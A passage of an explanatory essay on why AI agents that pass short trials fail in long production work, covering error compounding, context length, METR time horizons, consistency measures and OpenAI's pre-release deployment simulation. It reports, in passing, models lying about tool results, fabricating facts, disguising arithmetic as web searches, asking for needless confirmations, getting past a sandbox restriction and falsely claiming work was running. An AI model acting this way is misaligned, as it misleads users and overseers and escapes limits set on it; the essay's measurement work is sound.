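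Larger models coped better with a long history, but not with errors in it. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but were less accurate when it contained them. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their training rewarded solving tasks over continuing text, or because the setup deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh.

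Telling models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the checking itself.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. Even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. When reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432.

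The experiment with rewritten histories shows that mistakes in the context do harm beyond the effect of its length. It doesn't separate length from the number of turns, because a flawless history of 100 turns has more of both than a shorter history. To come closer to separating them, another of the paper's experiments kept the total number of additions the same and divided them into many short turns or a few long ones. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did well at both extremes and badly in between. The division affected the results, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine them.

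### After the first mistake

Self-conditioning can't cause an agent's first mistake, because until then its history contains none. Suppose the refund agent errs on 1% of steps that follow a correct step and on 5% of steps that follow an incorrect one. It will get through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, the same as if its error rate were always 1%. Self-conditioning therefore makes no difference to a task that a single mistake ruins, but it matters when the agent could recover, because it makes further mistakes more likely.

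*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls the ratio between these two error rates the stickiness ratio, which is 5 in the example. A high ratio doesn't prove self-conditioning, because errors can also cluster when an agent builds on a wrong value. If the agent misreads an order's total, it may do the later steps correctly but still calculate the wrong refund and include that amount in its letter to the customer.

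*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, calls these cascade errors. Together with memory failures and failures to keep track of the analysis, they made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and a larger share of other models' errors. Cascade errors were the largest group. Hiding the earlier mistake from the agent would not fix them, because later steps would still use the wrong figure.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that failures resembling it make up 20% of the total on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). These estimates are loose because an agent may get stuck in a loop for other reasons.

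An agent may even benefit from mistakes it has already repaired. Duan and colleagues found that when an agent recovered from two errors of the same type, the second recovery took no longer than the first in 79.4% of cases. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that training on whole sessions helped mainly with long execution and error recovery, and did not consistently improve single steps. A trial with short tasks would miss most of that improvement.

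### The case for steps

Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026) argues that the number of steps is to blame. The study covers six open models, with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and three commercial systems. The models performed four kinds of synthetic task, including a loop of tool use, at five lengths, for a total of 10,664 trajectories. The context varied in three ways.

| Condition | What the model had in its context | Slope |
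|---|---|---|
| Natural | The full history, which grew with each step | −0.44 |
| Compressed | A shortened history | −0.69 |
| Single prompt | The whole task in one request | −0.40 |

The slope measures how quickly the log-odds of success fall as the task gets longer, so a more negative number means a steeper decline. Success fell fastest with the compressed history, where it should have fallen most slowly if a growing context caused the decline. The difference from the natural condition is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶). The single-prompt condition, which had no growing history of turns, declined almost as fast as the natural one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and warns developers against trying to make agents more reliable by limiting the context.

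The result is good evidence that this kind of compression hurts, but it doesn't show that a long context is harmless. The compression also removed the agent's working notes, and without them an agent can fail because it has lost its place in the task, regardless of how a long context would have affected it.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) shows how much such notes can matter. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, had to make 196 tool calls to compute an MD5 hash, a code that depends on every character of the input. It had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one wrong digit would make the result wrong. With one provider, the model got the right answer in 21 of 34 finished runs, or 62%, whereas an agent with r = 0.99 would succeed 14% of the time. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, though some were abandoned development runs.

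When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, its success rate collapsed, even though the task still had the same 196 steps and the model had less text to read. Moving the reasoning word for word into the model's visible replies didn't help either, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Neither the number of steps nor the amount of text can explain these failures. The model seems to need its earlier reasoning to be where it learned to put it.

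### When a shorter context helps

Sinha and colleagues also shortened the context, but their result was the opposite of Mittal's. They let Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns, and it stayed accurate for longer as they made this window smaller. The two findings are compatible because the running sum requires only the last total from the model's history, so a short window removes old mistakes without removing anything the model needs. Mittal's compression removed material that the agent was still using.

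*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise found that when math problems were revealed piece by piece, models did worse if their past replies stayed in the context.

On longer tasks, the best amount of history may be somewhere in the middle. *YC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long-term planning and scores them by the money they end up with, kept the last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns in the context. Three of the four models did best with 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. GPT-5.4 Mini earned 123% more with 30 turns than with 20. All four got worse beyond their best setting. The exact numbers are unreliable because each setting had only three runs, but the pattern doesn't fit Mittal's warning or a rule that less context is always better.

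Losing context can also add steps. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes a configuration error that made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated work, so the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Anyone who plotted success against the number of steps in those runs would have blamed the extra steps for failures caused by lost context.

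### Problems with the step-count study

Mittal's data are also limited as a guide to production because they provide little evidence about agents at the context lengths where compaction usually starts. In the tool-use task, agents collapsed within 16 steps, which would be about 32,000 tokens at the refund agent's 2,000 tokens a step.

The samples also look small. If Mittal spread the trajectories evenly over nine models, four tasks, five lengths and three conditions, each combination had about 20 runs, and a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points. The pooled slopes are much more precise, but the results for any one model on the tool-use task are not. The table of those results also doesn't support the statement that every model started near perfect. A model that already fails on the shortest tasks has trouble with the task itself, so its later failures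 are weak evidence about length.

Mittal's projections for realistic tasks don't follow from the average reliability either. Mittal reports a mean r of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps, but 0.61^8 is about 0.02. The most likely explanation is that Mittal averaged the success curves of different models and tasks. For example, if 42% of the model-task combinations had an r close to 1 and the rest had an r of about 0.33, the mean r would be 0.61 and the average success rate at 8 steps would be 0.42. Averaging would also explain the projection of 0.24 at 100 steps, since 0.61^100 is practically zero. Such averages mix very good and very bad combinations, so a company that deploys one agent on one kind of task can't use them to predict its own success rate.

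Finally, many of the models are small or old. An average r of 0.61 is far below the 0.99 or better that a refund agent would need to be worth deploying.

### More text with the same number of steps

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) kept the number of steps constant and added text. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, add two integers and report whether it had seen the record's code before. Serval scored the three parts separately and ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

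Without added text, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in every run. The additions hardly changed by comparison. The block stayed in the context only for the current step, so at step 100 the typical prompt was 14% longer than before, which makes total length an unlikely cause. The interruption probably mattered more, since the model had been copying its last count and adding one.

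In another test, Serval made one count in the history 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time. Without the reminder, the error persisted even though the model had lost no skill, much like a wrong order total at the refund desk.

The model made more errors recognizing repeated codes late in the run, rising from about 2 per 1,000 steps to 11 after step 200. But it did not get worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. The extra errors came from repeats of codes it had seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run, and from new codes that it wrongly reported as repeats, so late steps were harder than early ones. Serval notes that the design can't be used to determine whether the cause was time,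 context length or the number of codes to remember.

### Evidence from newer models

Serval's model was small and answered without reasoning, and the models in which Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning either had no thinking mode or had it switched off. Tests on newer models are less clear-cut but closer to production conditions.

Zeng and colleagues gave agents the same 15 tasks while increasing the amount of text in the environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 15%, and GPT-5.2's from 72% to 21%. At first the agents also made more tool calls as the text grew, so steps and context increased together. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of calls leveled off for most models, but success rates kept falling. GPT-5.2's, for instance, dropped from 44% to 21%. Extra steps can hardly explain this later decline. Either a long context or the larger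 environment might explain it, because the agents left more and more of the environment unread.

On programming tasks in unfamiliar code, the number of steps a model takes barely predicts its score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports a score of 63.7 for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 33 steps, and 67.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, with a median of 160. Within each model, the correlation between a run's steps and its score was between −0.15 and +0.17. This counts against a crude version of the step theory, in which every action carries the same risk. It doesn't refute r^H, because many of the steps an agent takes may be optional checks that make success more likely.

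Agents can even score higher on very long runs than on short ones. *StoreBench* (2026) had agents run a simulated online store for a year, with up to twelve operations a day, or 4,380 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.97 on the full year and 0.67 on the short tasks, and most other models improved too. This shows that thousands of steps needn't ruin a score when one day's mistakes have little effect on the next day. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which in four of nine attempts asserted that a background process was running the store and then waited. The comparison doesn't show that length helps, because the full-year run had no scripted crises and used a different harness from the short tasks, with compaction and extended thinking.

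The most careful study of frontier models is *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). It paused agents that had just entered a wrong value in a planning task, restored the environment exactly, edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. The score was the share of the next few entries that ended up correct. The study did not vary the number of steps, and it did not meaningfully vary the length of the context.

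| History that the model received | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the mistake | 50% |
| With a neutral note added | 51% |
| With a note that named the mistake and gave the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the right value, but one helped and the other hurt. In the running sum, the mistake exists only in the chat history, so correcting the history removes it. A production agent also changes databases, and rewriting its history doesn't undo those changes. If a compaction summary lists a failed refund as sent, the agent will probably close the complaint.

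Pakhomov and colleagues found the same pattern in AppWorld, the sandbox of everyday applications. When a database change had not taken effect, reporting success instead of an error lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change had taken effect, reporting success raised the rate from 38% to 49%. The helpful note in the first experiment has limited practical use, because a real harness seldom has the right value and a note that only flagged the mistake had no clear effect.

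These results suggest that the number of steps and the length of the context are a poor way to divide the causes. What the context contains, and whether it matches the environment, can change success considerably even when neither number changes. For the shop, cutting old text is worth trying, but only if the agent keeps its notes, its instructions and an accurate record of what it has done.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

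A better experiment would vary steps, tokens and environment size independently, using a current model and realistic tasks. For the refund agent, it could start with 10 dependent decisions, 20,000 tokens and 50 customers, then change one of these at a time.

| Change | What stays the same | What a drop in success would support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 dependent decisions | Tokens and customers | Accumulated errors |
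| 20,000 to 200,000 tokens | Decisions and customers | Context pressure |
| 50 to 500,000 customers | Decisions and tokens | A larger environment as a different task |

To hold the total number of tokens constant, the tools would return about 2,000 tokens per decision in the basic condition but only 200 when there are 100 decisions. *MT-PingEval* (2026) similarly divides a fixed number of tokens in a conversation into more or fewer turns. The extra text should come from real emails and logs rather than harmless padding. Searches would have to return equally long results from the small and large customer files, so that only the number of similar customers changes.

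Running all eight combinations would also show whether the factors make each other's effects worse. About 400 runs on different tasks, or 50 per combination, would usually be enough to detect a factor that lowers average success from 90% to 80%. Detecting how the factors interact would take considerably more runs.

The harness should keep the agent's working notes in every condition, since Mittal's compressed condition did not keep them. Other runs could stop the agent halfway and let it continue with its own history, a corrected history, or both a corrected history and a corrected database. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) adds a useful control for such edits, a history shortened by the same amount, which separates the effect of removing particular replies from the effect of having less text.

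The hardest part is deciding what counts as a step. Wang and colleagues list seven ways to measure the length of a run, including tool calls, tokens, elapsed time and changes to outside systems. The agent that waited for a reply from "Alex Turner" took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent. The experiment should therefore count the decisions a task requires, and those decisions should be equally difficult in the short and long versions. Ten ordinary refunds on one account, each depending on the balance left by the last, would come close to meeting that requirement, though a real 100-step dispute is probably harder.

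## Do more capable models close the gap?

Many of the failures so far come from small or older models, so the shop may hope that better models will close the gap between its trial and production. A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes at each step, fix more of the ones it makes and handle long contexts better. If production differs from the trial only in requiring more skill, a sufficiently skilled agent would do about equally well in both.

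### The optimistic case

The best evidence for this hope is the growth of METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures them. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate instead. It then runs each agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. If t is the length and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

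success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| When METR reported it | Agent | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Under an hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
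| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, aims to explain the figure for Opus 4.5. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months considered that prediction much too conservative.

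METR's original paper (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with roughly threefold at the earlier pace.

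Suppose METR's curve applied to refunds, with β = 1, and a person took ten minutes to handle a simple refund and an hour to handle a difficult dispute.

| | Horizon of 50 minutes | Horizon of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Simple refund | 83% | 99.6% |
| Difficult dispute | 45% | 98% |

A shop that tested only simple refunds would overestimate its success on disputes by 38 percentage points with the shorter horizon, but would be off by only 2 points with the longer one.

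Better models can also finish the same work sooner. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on computer work such as filling in forms and updating customer records. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Some of the time saved may come from a faster model rather than fewer steps. But if an agent's reliability at each step stayed at r = 0.99 and it could do a 100-step task in 53 steps, its chance of success would rise from 37% to 59%.

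The high percentages for refunds come from the part of the curve where the data are weakest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks had faulty graders, even a perfect agent would not reach 99%.

### What human time leaves out

METR warns that a time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent may therefore finish a task that takes a person two hours without nearly filling its context window, so a longer horizon doesn't by itself show that the agent handles a full context or compaction well.

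Even benchmarks of "long-horizon" work can have short sessions. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare workflows with many rules, stops each run after 30 minutes. In early experiments, 99% of Claude Opus 4.7's runs ended within about 15 minutes, so *CHI-Bench* set the limit at roughly twice that.

The horizon doesn't measure the number of runs either. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same rule, 20,000 refunds are 20,000 short tasks. The horizon also doesn't measure environment size, although a larger environment may slow a person down too. METR's tasks are self-contained, and it compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers with little knowledge of the project. No task in its suite requires the agent to know what an experienced employee at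 the refund desk knows, such as which staff notes are out of date and which customers share an account.

More capable models can't always make up for information missing from the environment. In the reservation experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, even the newest models went ahead when the search gave no sign of a second match. A time horizon of a week would not have helped, because the result looked exactly like that of a search with only one match.

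### How firm the horizons are

Estimates of the longest horizons are also the least certain. When an agent solves nearly all the hardest tasks in a test, the test can show that the agent's horizon is long but not how long. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes more than a year. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Rein wrote of the 2026 results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The November update added tasks that take people much longer.

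*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Getting one or two more of them right could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning projects, which AI companies specifically train their models to do, though the post doesn't accuse them of training for METR's chart. It argues that progress on these tasks may not carry over to others, so a shop that does other kinds of work may not see the same gains.

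The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

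Nguyen and Fithian questioned what equal jumps in the horizon mean, though they did not challenge the exponential growth. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most refunds would probably fall within that 2-to-30-minute range, where human time is a poor predictor of which tasks an agent will fail.

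They also saw no reason to expect the pattern to continue for longer tasks. The next tenfold increase could be unusually easy or unusually hard. Outside software, the time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time barely predicted success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found it a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. METR expects horizons in different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The trend is good evidence that models are improving fast, but the shop can't use METR's curve to predict its own success rate.

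### Work without an automatic check

METR accepts the criticism that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that a program can't score. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A coding agent can also pass every test and still leave something that a colleague wouldn't accept. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

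The November update partly addresses this by including tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer and is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear.

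At a refund desk, a program can check whether the money reached the right account. But deciding whether to make an exception for a loyal customer who missed the deadline takes judgment, and the right answer may depend on what the customer does over the next year. A trial scored by comparing databases would mainly cover the work a program can check, which is where models are improving fastest.

Models also look less capable in tests on real work than the horizons suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI capability. This is one organization's standard, and a model that falls short of it can still be useful. But the result shows that the best available score on general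 tests doesn't guarantee acceptable work in a particular office.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's published estimates of their models' horizons on internal work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from Epoch's capability index, and argues that the difference is enormous. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. A second comparison, with the best models available in September, gives ratios of 133 and 177. The extrapolated horizon in that comparison is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

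Naam compares internal data with an extrapolation, so some of the gap could come from the extrapolation. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on tasks that can be done, again with β = 1.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours |
| 15% | 2.5 hours |
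| 19% | 30 minutes |
| 20% or more | None |

A share just under 20% would cut the horizon from 10 hours to OpenAI's 12 minutes with no change in the agent's skill. The internal figures therefore don't prove that the models are dozens of times weaker at real work than on benchmarks.

The cause matters less for predicting production, though. Real customers ask for impossible things, such as a refund on an order that the shop has no record of, and a trial in which every task has a known solution leaves out such requests. A better model can help by recognizing early that a request is impossible and saying so. Whether that counts as a success depends on how the shop measures it.

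### Getting it right every time

An average also hides how consistent an agent is. Suppose that two refund agents each succeed 80% of the time. One always completes 24 of the 30 trial tasks and always fails the other 6, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. A measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, tells them apart. With k = 8, the first agent scores 80% and the second scores 17%. (The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it goes up as k grows.)

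*CHI-Bench* gives the usual way to estimate it. If an agent passes c of n runs on a task, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. For an agent that passes five of six runs, pass^3 is 10/20, or 0.5. Simply cubing 5/6 would give 0.58, and on average that method overestimates consistency.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the best-known example, an old result from the customer-service benchmark tau-bench. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts, but it succeeded on all eight attempts at a task only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore quite dependable on some tasks, and on the rest it was erratic or failed almost always.

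*Beyond pass@1* also criticizes METR for not analyzing how much results vary between runs. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent reliably does half of them, or that it has a 50% chance on each one. METR's page includes data on this for one model, GPT-5. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, then after passing a task once it would have about an 83% chance of passing it again.

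Zhao cites a broader calculation by Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to find the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. Averaged across models, this length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a four-out-of-four horizon of about 5 hours. Even that estimate may be too high because, as Zhao notes, runs launched together can succeed or fail together for reasons such as shared infrastructure, which makes an agent seem more consistent than it is.

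*CHI-Bench* treats pass^3 as the figure that matters in practice because a healthcare workflow has to succeed in every case. That is a good reason to want high reliability, but it doesn't quite justify the measure. Each patient's case, like each customer's complaint, normally comes up once, and the share of cases that go wrong depends on the average success rate. Pass^k is more useful for showing whether an agent that passes a task once will pass it again. The first of the two refund agents will, so the shop can send the six kinds of complaint it fails to a person. The second agent could fail on any kind of complaint, so the shop can't plan around its failures.

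METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, so as models improve, they become more dependable on tasks of any given length. But the ratio between the two horizons has stayed about the same, which leaves a wide range of task lengths at which an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. That range has moved to longer tasks, and whether the shop's tasks fall within it depends on what it asks the agent to do.

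### Bigger jobs for better agents

When an agent improves, people usually give it harder work. A shop whose agent handles simple refunds well will be tempted to give it disputes, then supplier negotiations. Developers also build models for longer tasks, as OpenAI did with the model that spent an hour getting past a sandbox restriction.

Giving a more capable agent longer tasks can cancel out the improvement in production and even widen the gap. In the optimistic example, the agent with a 50-minute horizon completed 83% of ten-minute tasks and 45% of one-hour tasks. Its successor's horizon is 48 times as long. If people give the successor tasks that are also 48 times as long, which would take a person 48 hours, it will still complete only 45% of them. On the old ten-minute trial tasks, it scores 99.6%, so the gap between trial and production grows from 38 points to 54.

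That is the extreme case. A refund desk handles the complaints its customers send, and few would take anyone 48 hours to resolve. If the work stays the same, a better agent does narrow the gap. The tendency to give better agents larger tasks is probably strongest in programming and research, where there is always a larger project to hand over.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two models on a task whose scope can't grow. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Outside an experiment, many people would spend the 3.6 hours they saved on something more ambitious.

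### People who correct the agent

The participants in that pilot could steer the model as it worked, but in METR's time-horizon tests the agent works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit. At the shop, a customer may point out that the agent has the wrong order, or a supervisor may reject a payment. These corrections raise q, the share of repaired mistakes, so a trial without people can make production look riskier than it is.

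Staff who catch an agent's mistakes can greatly reduce how many remain. If the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and staff catch 80% of those mistakes, only 1% of refunds go wrong in the end, a fifth of what you'd expect from a trial of the agent alone. But people also make the agent's task harder when they reveal their requests piece by piece, which lowered models' scores considerably in Laban and Hayashi's experiments.

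Reviewing all 20,000 refunds a day at two minutes each would take about 83 people working eight-hour shifts. The shop will probably review fewer refunds as the agent improves, and reviewers may pay less attention when nearly everything they see is correct. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, but staff catch 20% of the mistakes instead of 80%. The share of refunds that go wrong falls only from 1% to 0.8%, or from 200 a day to 160. Testing the two models without reviewers would have suggested a fivefold drop in errors.

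Longer unattended sessions also make an agent's mistakes harder to correct. A supervisor who checks after every refund can stop a misunderstanding early, while one who reads only an end-of-day summary may find that the agent has already applied it to hundreds of customers. Stepping in isn't always enough, as Summer Yue found with OpenClaw.

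## Can behavior in production be forecast before release?

If the shop could see how a new agent handles production work before release, it wouldn't have to settle whether steps, context or environment size does the most harm. One way to try is to give the new agent recorded complaints that the current agent has already handled, and count its mistakes. If next month's complaints resemble last month's, the count should be a good forecast.

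The opposing view is that only production use reveals how an agent behaves, because releasing it changes the conditions it works under. Customers learn what the new agent will agree to, staff give it harder cases, and its actions alter the records it reads later. Krentsel and colleagues hold a version of this view, arguing that no test before release can certify that its assumptions match the world.

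OpenAI has tried the first approach on its own models and published the forecasts next to what happened.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method, which its authors call deployment simulation. It has six steps.

1. Sample past conversations at random from the current model's traffic, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
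2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. Freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions.
6. After release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. The conversation doesn't show how the user would have responded to that reply, because the user was answering a different model. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

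The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including forbidden content such as harassment and misleading actions such as inventing a tool's results. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the conversations both before and after release, so any mistake it makes consistently will cancel out of the comparison. The study therefore tests forecasts of what the grader flags, which may differ from the true rate of misbehavior.

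The sample also leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and all traffic from other companies' software. A refund agent built on an OpenAI model would belong to that last group.

### What the forecasts got right

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which behaviors would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers only forbidden content. Over three releases, 13 rates for categories of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts 7.

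Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no violations from any of the models and so couldn't show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. Part of the simulation's lead therefore comes from extremism prompts that had become too easy. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

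The forecast rates were usually within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
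|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row shows the method's best result. The rate of lying about tools roughly tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. OpenAI could not have predicted that rate from experience with GPT-5.2 alone.

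The researchers also found, in hindsight, that their automated search for new kinds of misbehavior would have caught calculator hacking before release. In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a web search. This was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in this traffic, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of whether the search would find something rarer.

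The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, but it deserves less weight than it seems to. Some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that reflects these differences will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

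### What they got wrong

On the GPT-5.4 test, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one (p = 0.66). The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, about as many as expected by chance.

The researchers' score gives common behaviors the most weight, and the simulation lost overall because of one category, fabricated facts. It predicted that these would fall by half, but they rose. Excluding that category would have put the simulation slightly ahead, while excluding lying about tools, where it did best, would have made it lose by far more. The overall result is weak evidence for either side because it depends so heavily on single categories.

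The simulation's predictions were closer than the old rates to the rates after release for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasizes the first group because large changes matter most for the decision to release. However, the old rates are by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in that group, so the comparison favors the simulation. Also, nobody knows before release which behaviors will be in which group.

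The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. It also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000, when the rate actually tripled. A team that relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

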